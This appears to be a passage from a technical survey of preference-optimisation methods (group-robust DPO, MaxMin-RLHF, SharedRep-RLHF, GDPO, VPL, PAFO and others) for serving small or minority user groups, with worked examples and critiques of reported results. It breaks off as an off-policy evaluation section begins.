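The prediction would still be 50% even if B supplied 0.1% of the log or made up 0.1% of the people the model should serve. A worst-group objective can therefore give a very small group as much influence as everyone else combined.

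### Group-robust DPO, one update at a time

Ramesh and colleagues apply this objective to DPO. They abbreviate their method GRPO, which usually stands for the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each group has a weight α_g, and the weights add up to 1. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a random pair from the log. In the 95/5 log, about one draw in 20 comes from B.
2. Multiply the weight of that pair's group by exp( η · (N/N_g) · loss ), where N is the number of pairs in the log, N_g is the number from the group and η is a step size.
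3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Apply the ordinary DPO update for the pair, multiplied by α_g · N/N_g.

The loss is the usual positive one, −log σ(…). The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign, and copying it literally would reverse both the weight changes and the model updates.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, η is 0.01, and the average loss is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. A typical pair from B raises B's weight to 0.545, and the model update for that pair is then 10.9 times its normal size. A typical pair from A hardly changes the weights, and its update is about half the normal size, but pairs from A are 19 times as common. After 100 draws, B's weight would be about 0.60. After 1,000 draws, it would be 0.98 if the losses stayed the same, though in practice B's loss should fall as the model learns more from B's pairs.

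Since N_g/N is the training share p_g, the multiplier in the last step is α_g/p_g, which is the importance weight with α_g in place of the target share. Group-robust DPO is therefore importance weighting with target shares that change during training, and like any weighting, it adds no information about B.

Rare, large updates also make training less stable. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, as it is when a developer trains only the model's last layer. Their bound on the error after T updates is proportional to √(N/(N_min · T)), where N is the size of the whole log and N_min is the size of its smallest group. To reach the same bound, a log with a 95/5 split needs ten times as many updates as one with two equal groups.

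The method also differs from Sagawa and colleagues' version by adding the group's name or number to each prompt. The model can then learn to answer groups A and B differently, so it isn't limited to 50% when they disagree. However, prompts must also identify the user's group when the model is in use.

### The synthetic tests

Ramesh and colleagues first tested group-robust DPO on 300 artificial preference pairs from two groups, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. The answers were eight numbered options, and a formula determined how much each group liked each one. The baselines were plain DPO and DPO with importance weights that made the groups count equally.

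| Differences between the groups | Result for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Size only (20% and 80% of pairs) | Group-robust DPO slightly better than importance weighting |
| Difficulty only (equal sizes) | Importance weighting identical to plain DPO, group-robust DPO better than both |
| Size and difficulty | Group-robust DPO clearly better than both |

A group was harder to learn if its members liked the two options in its pairs almost equally. When groups are the same size, every importance weight is 1, so importance weighting can't help the harder group, but group-robust DPO can because its weights depend on each group's loss.

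The first row is closest to the case of a small group with ordinary preferences, and there the simpler method did almost as well. A developer whose only problem is a skewed log may gain little from the more complex method.

The researchers also tried a group-robust version of *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one so that each pair has a finite target margin. In some of the additional experiments, the robust version overfitted and chose worse options for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO. Group-robust DPO still did best in those experiments.

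### Five countries and one small language model

Ramesh and colleagues ran a test on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on questions from five countries. This experiment compared IPO, rather than DPO, with its group-robust version.

Averaged over five seeds, the robust version gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-fitted countries. During training it moved weight towards "Groups 2 and 5". The paper doesn't say which countries these were, but if the numbers follow the order in which it lists them, they were Egypt and Japan:

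| Country | Pairs | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 712 | Yes |
| Nigeria | 572 | No |
| Egypt | 570 | Yes |
| India | 376 | No |
| China | 309 | No |

On this numbering, the method reduced the weight on India and China, the two smallest groups. Egypt and Japan were already the worst-fitted countries before preference training, which the researchers attribute to the original Gemma model. The experiment is therefore evidence that the objective helps groups whose answers a model predicts poorly. It provides much less evidence about small groups, since even China supplied 12% of the pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of the data for testing, so China had only about 31 test pairs.

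The data also contain no disagreement within countries. In each pair, the preferred answer was the country's most common choice and the rejected one was another option picked at random. If 51% of Nigerians chose one option and 49% another, the data would show only the first as Nigeria's preference. Higher accuracy for Nigeria therefore means closer agreement with the most common Nigerian answer. The prompts also named the country, so the model never had to give one answer for all countries.

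### MaxMin-RLHF

Group-robust DPO compares groups by their losses, while *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares them by reward. The paper begins with the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that a single reward can't represent groups with different preferences.

Two groups are enough to see why. In the example where 80% of A and 20% of B prefer the first answer, a single reward fitted to the 95/5 log predicts 77%. That is 57 points away from B's true figure, and in general the error is

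error for B = (1 − B's share of the log) × difference between the groups

or 0.95 × 60 points. The paper's theorem extends this to the trained model. It gives a minimum for how much reward a group loses compared with a model made only for that group. The minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual.

MaxMin-RLHF presents the limits of training on a single reward as an "impossibility" result, which is a strong word for them. A developer who uses several rewards still has to produce one model, and if two groups want opposite answers, that model can't suit both as well as separate models would. MaxMin-RLHF changes how much each group loses by sharing a model.

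The method's first stage uses expectation–maximisation to sort raters into groups without demographic labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, then retrains each reward model on its members' pairs, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the language model against these reward models. Each update aims to raise the reward, minus the usual KL penalty, for whichever group currently has the lowest.

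Comparing groups by reward can mislead in a way that comparing them by loss does not, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of group A's rewards would make A look much better served than group B without changing any predicted choice.

In the larger experiment, GPT-4 played 60 raters from two groups with different tastes. The researchers varied the groups' relative sizes and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

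| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Three-quarters of the minority's decline occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. This is consistent with majority rule, under which the reward model would predict the larger group's preferences wherever the two groups disagree, as soon as one is clearly larger. At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

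The evidence that MaxMin training helps small groups is weaker. For the minority in one of the three simulated populations, answers from the MaxMin model beat the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a single-reward model trained at 10:1. But the researchers appear to have trained MaxMin on an even split, so the fair comparison is with a single-reward model trained at 1:1, which won 52% of the time. In the other two populations, MaxMin's advantage over that model was 2 and 3 percentage points. Each evaluation used 50 prompts, so all three differences could be due to chance.

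A smaller experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. One review could satisfy both groups, which makes the task much easier than choosing between incompatible answers.

### How small can the minority be?

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. MaxMin performed worse for the minority as its share shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

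MaxMin fits a separate reward model to each group. The objective may give the minority priority, but if the minority's reward model is inaccurate, the language model will be trained toward preferences the minority doesn't hold. In theory, each reward model's error is proportional to 1/√N_g, where N_g is the number of preference pairs from that group, so the error is about 4.5 times as large with 100 pairs as with 2,000.

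The 20% figure therefore describes one simulated task with a particular amount of data and is not a general threshold. The theory depends on the number of pairs, and 1% of a million logged pairs is 10,000 pairs.

SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups care about the same few qualities but to different degrees. For film reviews, these might be brevity and positivity. The reward for group g is

r_g(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B · w_g

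where φ(x, y) is a long list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, the matrix B condenses it into K shared qualities, and w_g is a list of K mixing weights that add up to 1. Everyone's pairs help to learn B. Only w_g is specific to a group, and with K = 2 it contains a single free number. A separate reward model would have to learn a weight for every number in φ.

The experiments testing this used film reviews and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In GSM8K, the majority wanted brief solutions, the minority wanted solutions built around guiding questions, and both put some weight on correctness. Formulas and trained classifiers replaced human raters. The table shows the answers' scores on the minority's criteria.

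| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Neither method came close to the scores of a MaxMin model trained on the true criteria, which were 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for GSM8K.

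SharedRep did better at every minority share for reviews and at the three smallest shares for GSM8K. At 15% and 20% on GSM8K, MaxMin was ahead and also beat the model trained on the true criteria more often than SharedRep did, although the paper's text describes SharedRep as dominating on that measure. This pattern would make sense if sharing structure across groups helps a group with few pairs but constrains one with enough data for its own reward model. It is harder to explain why, on GSM8K, MaxMin scored higher at 1% than at 5% and SharedRep got slightly worse as the minority grew, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gaps.

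### Does the error shrink with the whole log?

Mukherjee and colleagues also claim a stronger theoretical result, that the error in every group's reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole log. For a group with 5% of the pairs, that would make the bound about 4.5 times smaller than MaxMin's.

The claimed bound can't hold in general. Suppose a developer already knows the shared qualities exactly and only needs to learn how much group B values brevity compared with positivity. Pairs from group A contain no information about that. If B supplied no pairs, the bound would still approach zero as A's pairs accumulated, even though the developer couldn't know B's mixing weights.

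The problem seems to be one step of the proof in an extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025). The proof sums errors over the pairs from every group, then moves a single group's error outside the sum, which is valid only if all the groups have the same error. The paper's proof that SharedRep outperforms MaxMin relies on this result, so that proof is in doubt too.

A correct bound would probably have one term for the error in the shared qualities, which shrinks as the whole log grows, and another for the error in a group's mixing weights, which shrinks only as the group's own pairs increase. The second term could still be small, because estimating one or two numbers from 500 pairs is much easier than estimating hundreds. But A's pairs help the model learn a quality only if A's choices depend on it. If only B cares whether a solution proceeds by guiding questions, nearly all the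 evidence about that quality has to come from B's pairs.

### Robust training without group labels

Other methods protect against a range of possible populations without dividing the log into groups. Xu and colleagues propose two versions of DPO that minimise the worst-case loss over all distributions within a set distance of the log.

KLDPO measures this distance with the KL divergence. In the worst case, each pair's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more weight on poorly fitted pairs. With τ = 1, a pair whose recorded choice has a probability of 10% under the model gets nine times the weight of a pair whose choice has a probability of 90%. This reweighting can help a minority whose choices the model predicts badly, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. It can't prepare the model for kinds of prompts that never appear in the log, because it only changes the weights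 of existing pairs.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another. Its worst case can therefore include slightly altered examples. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty when small changes to an example would greatly change its loss.

Jian and Yang's TPO combines protection at three levels. At the group level, the weights can move only a limited distance from the training shares. With a limit of 0.2, B's weight could rise from 0.05 to at most 0.25, whereas group-robust DPO could raise it almost to 1. At the prompt level, training slightly changes each prompt's numerical representation in the way that raises the loss most. At the label level, the method assumes up to a fraction ρ of the recorded choices might be wrong. This gives each pair a finite target margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, whereas DPO would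 keep increasing the margin.

The TPO experiment used a dataset of emotional texts, with preferences supplied by reward functions. Its groups were six clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. The table gives preference accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, after the mix of clusters changed.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| WDPO | 82.7% | 78.9% |
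| TPO, group level only | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| TPO, prompt level only | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| TPO, all three levels | 84.6% | 81.7% |

The group level alone, which is closely related to group-robust DPO, raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, even though it should guard against a change in the mix of groups. Changing the prompts helped much more. With a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, the group level alone made no difference to the worst group, and WDPO did 2.6 points worse than DPO. Jian and Yang didn't include KLDPO in this comparison.

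The theoretical guarantee for TPO is also weak for small groups. The bound on its error shrinks in proportion to n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the size of the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs from that group.

### Lost quality, noisy groups and missing groups

Training for the worst-off group can make answers worse for everyone else. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of tuned methods, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Giving most users a few more mediocre film recommendations may be acceptable if it means a minority is told the correct notice period, but not if the minority only gets slightly better film recommendations.

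A developer can also choose an intermediate objective. Ramesh and colleagues suggest giving each group the weight

(1 − χ) · μ_g + χ · α_g

where μ_g is a fixed weight, such as the target share, and χ runs from 0 (ordinary weighting) to 1 (only the worst group counts). If B's target share is 0.30 and B is the worst-off group, χ = 0.5 gives it a weight of up to 0.65. This seems more sensible than either extreme for a group that is both small and badly served, though the paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

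Noise is a more serious problem, because a group can have a high loss without being badly served. Suppose that 90% of A and 60% of B choose the correct one of two answers, and B's lower figure is due to careless clicking. No model can reduce B's loss below 0.67, the entropy of its choices, so B remains the group with the highest loss. The worst-group objective makes the model predict 60% for everyone, which raises A's loss from 0.33 to 0.55. With β = 1, the model then gives the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 88.5% under the pooled loss.

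KLDPO has the same weakness for individual pairs, since a wrong label and a sincere minority preference can produce equally high losses. Reliability weighting does the opposite and gives such pairs less weight. Neither method can distinguish the two cases without more information about the raters. A better measure for groups would be the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for it, but estimating that minimum requires many pairs from the group, and a small group has few.

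Finally, the maximum is taken only over the groups the developer has defined. If the groups are "under 65" and "65 and over", the objective does not specifically protect older speakers of a rare dialect. Defining more groups makes each one smaller, so which one looks worst and gets the extra weight depends more on chance.

Groups may be useful even when they are imperfectly specified. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO maintained high worst-group accuracy in some experiments with such groups. MaxMin's clustering can find groups that nobody defined in advance, and in the GPT-4 simulation it assigned all the raters to the correct groups after four rounds. Real raters within a group disagree far more than the simulated ones did. If a developer sets the number of clusters to two, the method will produce two, even if a third, much smaller group has different preferences. People who gave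 no feedback are not in any cluster, so the training objective includes no loss for them.

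## Does it help to record who gave the feedback, or to collect it differently?

Recording which choices came from the same person helps, because linked choices can reveal disagreement that you can't see in an anonymous log. Showing raters more varied answers also helps, and in one set of experiments it made a much bigger difference than drawing the answers from 21 models instead of one. Neither change guarantees that small groups benefit. In tests on simulated users, some reward models designed to learn individual preferences did no better than an ordinary reward model for users with rare tastes.

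### Two choices by the same person

As the tenant example showed, an anonymous log can look the same whether everyone slightly prefers the short answer or a minority strongly prefers the longer one. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues prove a broader version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' result. With at least two types of user and two answers, no method can reliably use anonymous choices to rank answers by average reward, even if the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

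Shirali and colleagues focus on the average partly because the zero of each type's reward scale is arbitrary, so a sensible way of combining rewards shouldn't depend on it. They show that only weighted sums meet this condition, which rules out the MaxMin objective. They weight everyone equally but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Now suppose each tenant makes the same choice twice, independently:

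| Population | Short answer wins one comparison | Same tenant picks it both times |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenant slightly prefers it | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| 80% mildly prefer it, 20% strongly prefer the longer one | 58.5% | 42.8% |

The second column of figures distinguishes the two populations, and the developer needs to know nothing about the tenants except which choices belong together. Real people would remember their first choice, so Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of choices that one person made about different questions. They then use it to estimate how often someone would make the same choice twice. This gives an estimate of V, the variance between people in the reward gap between two answers. If h is the gap implied by the language model, ordinary DPO predicts that the first answer wins with probability σ(h). The corrected version predicts

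σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The extra term is needed because the curve bends: when people differ, the average of their chances of choosing an answer isn't the chance for someone with average preferences.

In a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three equally common types of user, DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, although the average reward was highest on either side of it. The corrected version favoured those two peaks, and values of α above 1 brought the corrected version even closer to the best model.

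Linked choices can show that some tenants consistently disagree, but they still don't show how much those tenants have at stake. If the minority's preference were far stronger, both percentages in the bottom row of the table would barely change.

### Feedback from every type of user

A developer with a larger budget could ask one person of each type to judge every pair of answers. Suppose A prefers the first answer by 1 unit and B prefers the second by 3, and the groups are equally large. The second answer is then better by 1 unit on average. Both raters choose the first answer 3.5% of the time and the second 25.6% of the time. The ratio of these figures is e^(−2), and −2 is the sum of the two gaps, 1 − 3. This works for any number of types because σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t:

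P(all choose the first) / P(all choose the second) = e^(sum of the gaps)

Dividing the sum by the number of types gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues therefore train only on unanimous pairs and multiply DPO's implied gap by the number of types. Their method is *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data it finds the model that is best for the average reward.

The method also wastes a lot of data. In this example, it discards the pairs on which the raters disagree, which are about 71% of the total. With ten types that are each evenly split, it would discard 99.8%.

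No loss of this kind can use the disagreements and remain consistent when there are more than three types, because split votes depend on more than the average. In the example, the odds that A picks the first answer and B the second, rather than the reverse, are e^4, where 4 is the difference between their gaps. A single language model implies only one gap for each pair of answers, so it doesn't predict how far apart A's and B's gaps are. Two populations with the same average could split in very different ways, and a loss that used their split votes would lead to different models.

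The researchers tested the unanimous method on Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's preference data relabelled by three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length texts. The trained model agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. But the researchers created the unanimous data by redrawing the three types' choices until all three agreed. The comparison therefore doesn't account for the discarded labels, and having to discard labels is the method's main weakness.

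As a more practical approach, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the log with the average and then running DPO. This uses all the data, but a small group's reward model would be unreliable for the same reason as in MaxMin-RLHF.

Another option is to collect richer answers from each rater. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, discusses using three-way or otherwise richer feedback to separate subpopulations that two-way choices mix up. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a 60/40 split may reflect lasting differences between people, or raters with no real preference who were forced to choose. An "equally good" button would help separate the two and would be very easy to add.

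### Learning a range of opinions

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied what happens to minority opinions during DPO. They took survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had GPT-3.5 write a reply expressing each possible opinion. As they trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, they measured the *reward margin*, which is the implied reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. The margin rose for pairs in which the preferred reply expressed the most common opinion. For pairs in which it expressed the least common opinion, the margin was negative and kept falling.

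When users disagree, a model that gives everyone the same answers can't match all of their preferences. If two people make opposite choices between the same two replies, a margin of 2 for one is a margin of −2 for the other, so the model can't have a positive margin for both.

Yao and colleagues avoid the conflict with Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which makes the model choose an opinion before writing the reply. They call this opinion a *belief*, b, and split the probability of a reply accordingly:

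π(y|x) = Σ π(b|x) · π(y|x, b)

One part of the loss trains the model to choose each belief as often as people in the group hold it, and the other is a DPO loss conditioned on that belief. Once the model has chosen "the EU is doing a bad job on climate change", a critical reply is the right one, and pairs from people who think otherwise no longer train the model against it.

The table shows the distance between the model's distribution of beliefs and the survey's. Zero would be a perfect match.

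| Country and model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, GPT-2 Large | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| US, Pythia 2.8B | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Pakistan, Pythia 2.8B | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| South Africa, Pythia 2.8B | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

GDPO came closest to the survey every time. DPO moved the models further from it than they had been after supervised fine-tuning, as the formula for exaggerated majorities predicts.

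However, these figures describe the beliefs the models chose, and the replies often didn't express them. GPT-4o judged that GDPO's replies expressed the chosen belief in only 47% to 63% of cases. GDPO did better than DPO in all six comparisons, but the replies users read could still have been quite unrepresentative.

With GDPO, a developer could take the target distribution of beliefs from a proper opinion survey and use the log only to learn how to write the replies, an advantage the paper mentions only briefly. This would correct for a skewed log even if few members of the minority had rated anything. It works only for questions with a known list of opinions, and GDPO requires a separate model for each group. It also wouldn't help the tenants, because giving a random 20% of them the longer answer would miss most of those who need it.

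### Learning one person's preferences

A model that serves individuals has to learn what each of them wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, propose a reward model with an extra input: z, a short list of numbers describing the user. A second network, the *encoder*, estimates z from a few of that person's earlier choices. Training maximises

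average of log P(choice | z) − KL( q(z | earlier choices) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is higher when z better predicts the person's other choices. The second keeps the encoder's estimate q close to a standard bell curve p unless the choices are evidence for a different estimate. The method, VPL, needs no demographic information. It learns something similar to SharedRep-RLHF's mixing weights, but for individuals. By contrast, MixDPO lets the strength of preferences vary without learning who prefers what.

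The chat experiments used simulated users. In one dataset, each user always preferred either the more helpful answer or the more honest one, according to existing scores, and the researchers left out pairs on which the users agreed. An ordinary reward model based on Llama 2 7B was right 47% of the time, and VPL was right 76% of the time. With four types of user and the smaller GPT-2, the ordinary model was right 53% of the time and VPL 61%. Poddar and colleagues say they had to build these datasets because no large, realistic ones existed.

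Because a new user has no earlier choices, Poddar and colleagues propose asking each one two to eight questions from a fixed set. VPL still beat the ordinary reward model when a quarter of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model. Someone who skips the questions will therefore probably get whatever the majority prefers.

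A skewed log makes this worse. Suppose 80% of B's members and 20% of A's would give a certain reply to each question, so every such reply multiplies the odds that a user belongs to B by four:

| Replies typical of B | Estimated chance of being in B, if 5% of the log is from B | If 30% is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 17% | 63% |
| 2 | 46% | 87% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% |

A system trained on the 95/5 log needs three such replies before it treats the user as a probable member of B. If B had its target share of 30% in the log, one reply would be enough. People in B would therefore have to answer more questions to get the same service.

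Choosing questions well can reduce how many users have to answer. In simulated robot tasks, VPL needed half as many questions when it picked those expected to reveal most about the user. Poddar and colleagues haven't tested this with chatbots.

### Do personalised reward models still fail minorities?

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested several personalised reward models on users with rare tastes. They simulated all the users. In the first dataset, Personal-LLM, 100 users each scored answers with their own mixture of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% whose preferences the others shared least. In the second, DSP, 500 users each liked one of five styles. Of these users, 85% liked either the business or the academic style, and 5% liked each of the other three.

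The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly. P-RLHF learns a separate list of numbers for each known user, and GPO predicts a person's choices from examples.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
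| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL and GPO were no better than the ordinary reward model for most of these minorities, and on DSP all three were less accurate than chance. This is probably because the training loss is still an average over a log in which common tastes dominate, and giving a model the user as an input doesn't make it use that input. Personal-LLM also had only 2,000 training pairs, which may have hurt VPL.

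PAFO starts from P-RLHF. The researchers train one model on everyone's pairs, then train a copy further on each minority's pairs to get a specialist. Finally, they train a single model to reproduce both the users' choices and the reward gap that the relevant specialist gives each pair. The developer needs group labels only during training.

The evidence that PAFO beats simple weighting is weak. Personal-LLM's minority consists of 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so the difference between PAFO's 75.0% and weighting's 73.3% is five pairs out of 300. The researchers also tried only very mild weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whereas a 15% minority would need a weight of about 5.7 to match the majority's total weight. The minority still loses accuracy by sharing one model with the majority. A specialist model reached 86.7% on the same minority, though its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%.

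Zhao and colleagues also varied how many past choices the model was given and found that the first choice helped more than the second. This doesn't show how well the method would work for a new user, because the model had already trained on 20 pairs from everyone it was tested on. Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments with rater ID numbers had the same limitation.

### When the answers are too alike

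All these methods learn from the answers that raters saw. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith. If both answers are secular, they will choose on some other basis, such as length, and the log will contain their choice but nothing about their faith.

More raters can't solve this. Write f for how religious an answer is and w for how much a person values that. The part of the reward gap that depends on w is

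w · ( f(y₁) − f(y₂) )

which is zero when the answers are equally religious, so a million such comparisons would leave w unknown. For close choices, the information in one comparison grows with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference is worth about four times as many raters.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike models' answers are. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three usually represented opposite ends and the middle of one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey:

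- *traditional* values (religion, family and authority) against *secular-rational* ones;
- *survival* values (economic and physical security) against *self-expression* (autonomy and tolerance).

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified the results. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

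That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so many people seem happy with it. Once those choices are excluded, an average American's position on each dimension is based on about three choices, so someone choosing at random could easily look traditional or secular. The models' scores average over many more prompts, which makes them look more uniform.

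The evidence about the range of available answers doesn't have this problem. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average across the models, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Setting the models to write more randomly didn't reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They simply ask one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although they did not ask for either by name.

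One experiment tested whether the change affects what a model can learn, using PRISM's prompts with answers from three sources. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred answers expressing one kind of value. The table shows how often GPT-4o then judged that Llama 3.1 8B expressed that value more after DPO training on these preferences than before.

| Preferred value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
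|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped with two of the values, but negatively correlated answers from a single model helped much more with all four. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results. Every label in a given run favoured the same value, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from these answers, but not that a minority's preference would survive in a mixed log. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method on only these two dimensions.

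### More raters, more varied answers or more labels per prompt?

The best use of a budget depends on what the log lacks. If B supplies 5% of the pairs and its members want something the answers already include, the developer needs more raters from B. If the answers never include it, the developer should first collect more varied answers. Independent sampling put a traditional answer in 15% of sets, and negatively correlated sampling put one in 60%. For learning a preference for traditional answers, switching to negatively correlated sampling might therefore help as much as having up to four times as many raters, and it requires only a different prompt.

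Having several people judge the same answers also helps show whether preferences vary by prompt or by person. Suppose B's members choose the long answer 60% of the time, and each prompt has one rater. Everyone might agree that long answers suit 60% of prompts, in which case the model should learn which prompts need them. Or B's members might split 60/40 on every prompt, in which case the model should learn which people want long answers. With two raters per prompt, the difference is obvious, because the raters would agree every time in the first case and 52% of the time in the second.

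However, extra labels on the same prompt give less information about other prompts, and they help a small group only if the developer chooses raters with that group in mind. If 5% of raters belong to B, a random panel of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built on these ideas, combines elements of both approaches. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers for 2,582 prompts. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which should make individual preferences easier to learn. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in words, so a developer can sometimes see whether someone chose an answer for its values or its length.

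### Recruitment, privacy and stereotypes

Recruiting a representative group of raters proved difficult even for Meta, which ran the project and paid $28 to $90 an hour. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the people who use generative AI in each country, so their target excluded non-users. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55, who struggled with the software and some of whom needed help by video call, made up 12% of the US raters and 4% of the Indian ones. All raters needed some English because the instructions were in English. Among the US raters, 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course.

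A second round of recruitment targeted the groups the first had missed. The researchers selected a subset that was roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it contains only 2,215 people and isn't balanced by education. Their earlier survey did match each country on education, which suggests that recruiting a broad sample to answer 20 questions is much easier than recruiting one for hours of annotation.

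Linked choices are also less private than anonymous ones. The project told raters not to give names or addresses, but it encouraged them to discuss topics like religion, family and politics. Someone with access to a person's 67 choices and their age, gender and ethnicity might be able to identify them, especially if they belong to a small group. Of the 505 French raters, about 8% were over 55 and 21% were immigrants. If the two traits are unrelated, only about eight people had both. Methods like VPL only need a code that links one person's choices, so developers using them can avoid storing demographics with the log. But z may still reveal someone's religion or politics if these affect which answers they like.

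Demographics predict individual preferences poorly, so group labels also invite stereotypes, such as that Indian users want traditional answers and French users secular ones. In the survey, the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, even though people within each country varied widely. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, such as travel and writing. For such questions, a country label would give the model almost no information about which values a user wants an answer to express.

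## Can logged data show how well a new model serves a small group?

Estimates from logged data are usually too imprecise to show how well a new model serves a small group. A developer who has corrected a model for group B wants to know how B's members would rate its answers, but the log contains only their ratings of an older model's answers. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the old ratings to estimate the new ones, but it requires many ratings from B, and some of its errors remain however large the log becomes.

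### Three ways to estimate a new model's value

Suppose each row of B's log contains a prompt x, an answer y and a rating s, which is 1 if the answer satisfied the person and 0 if it didn't. The logging policy is π_log and the new model is π. We want to estimate V, the share of the new model's answers that would satisfy B's members. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes three approaches.

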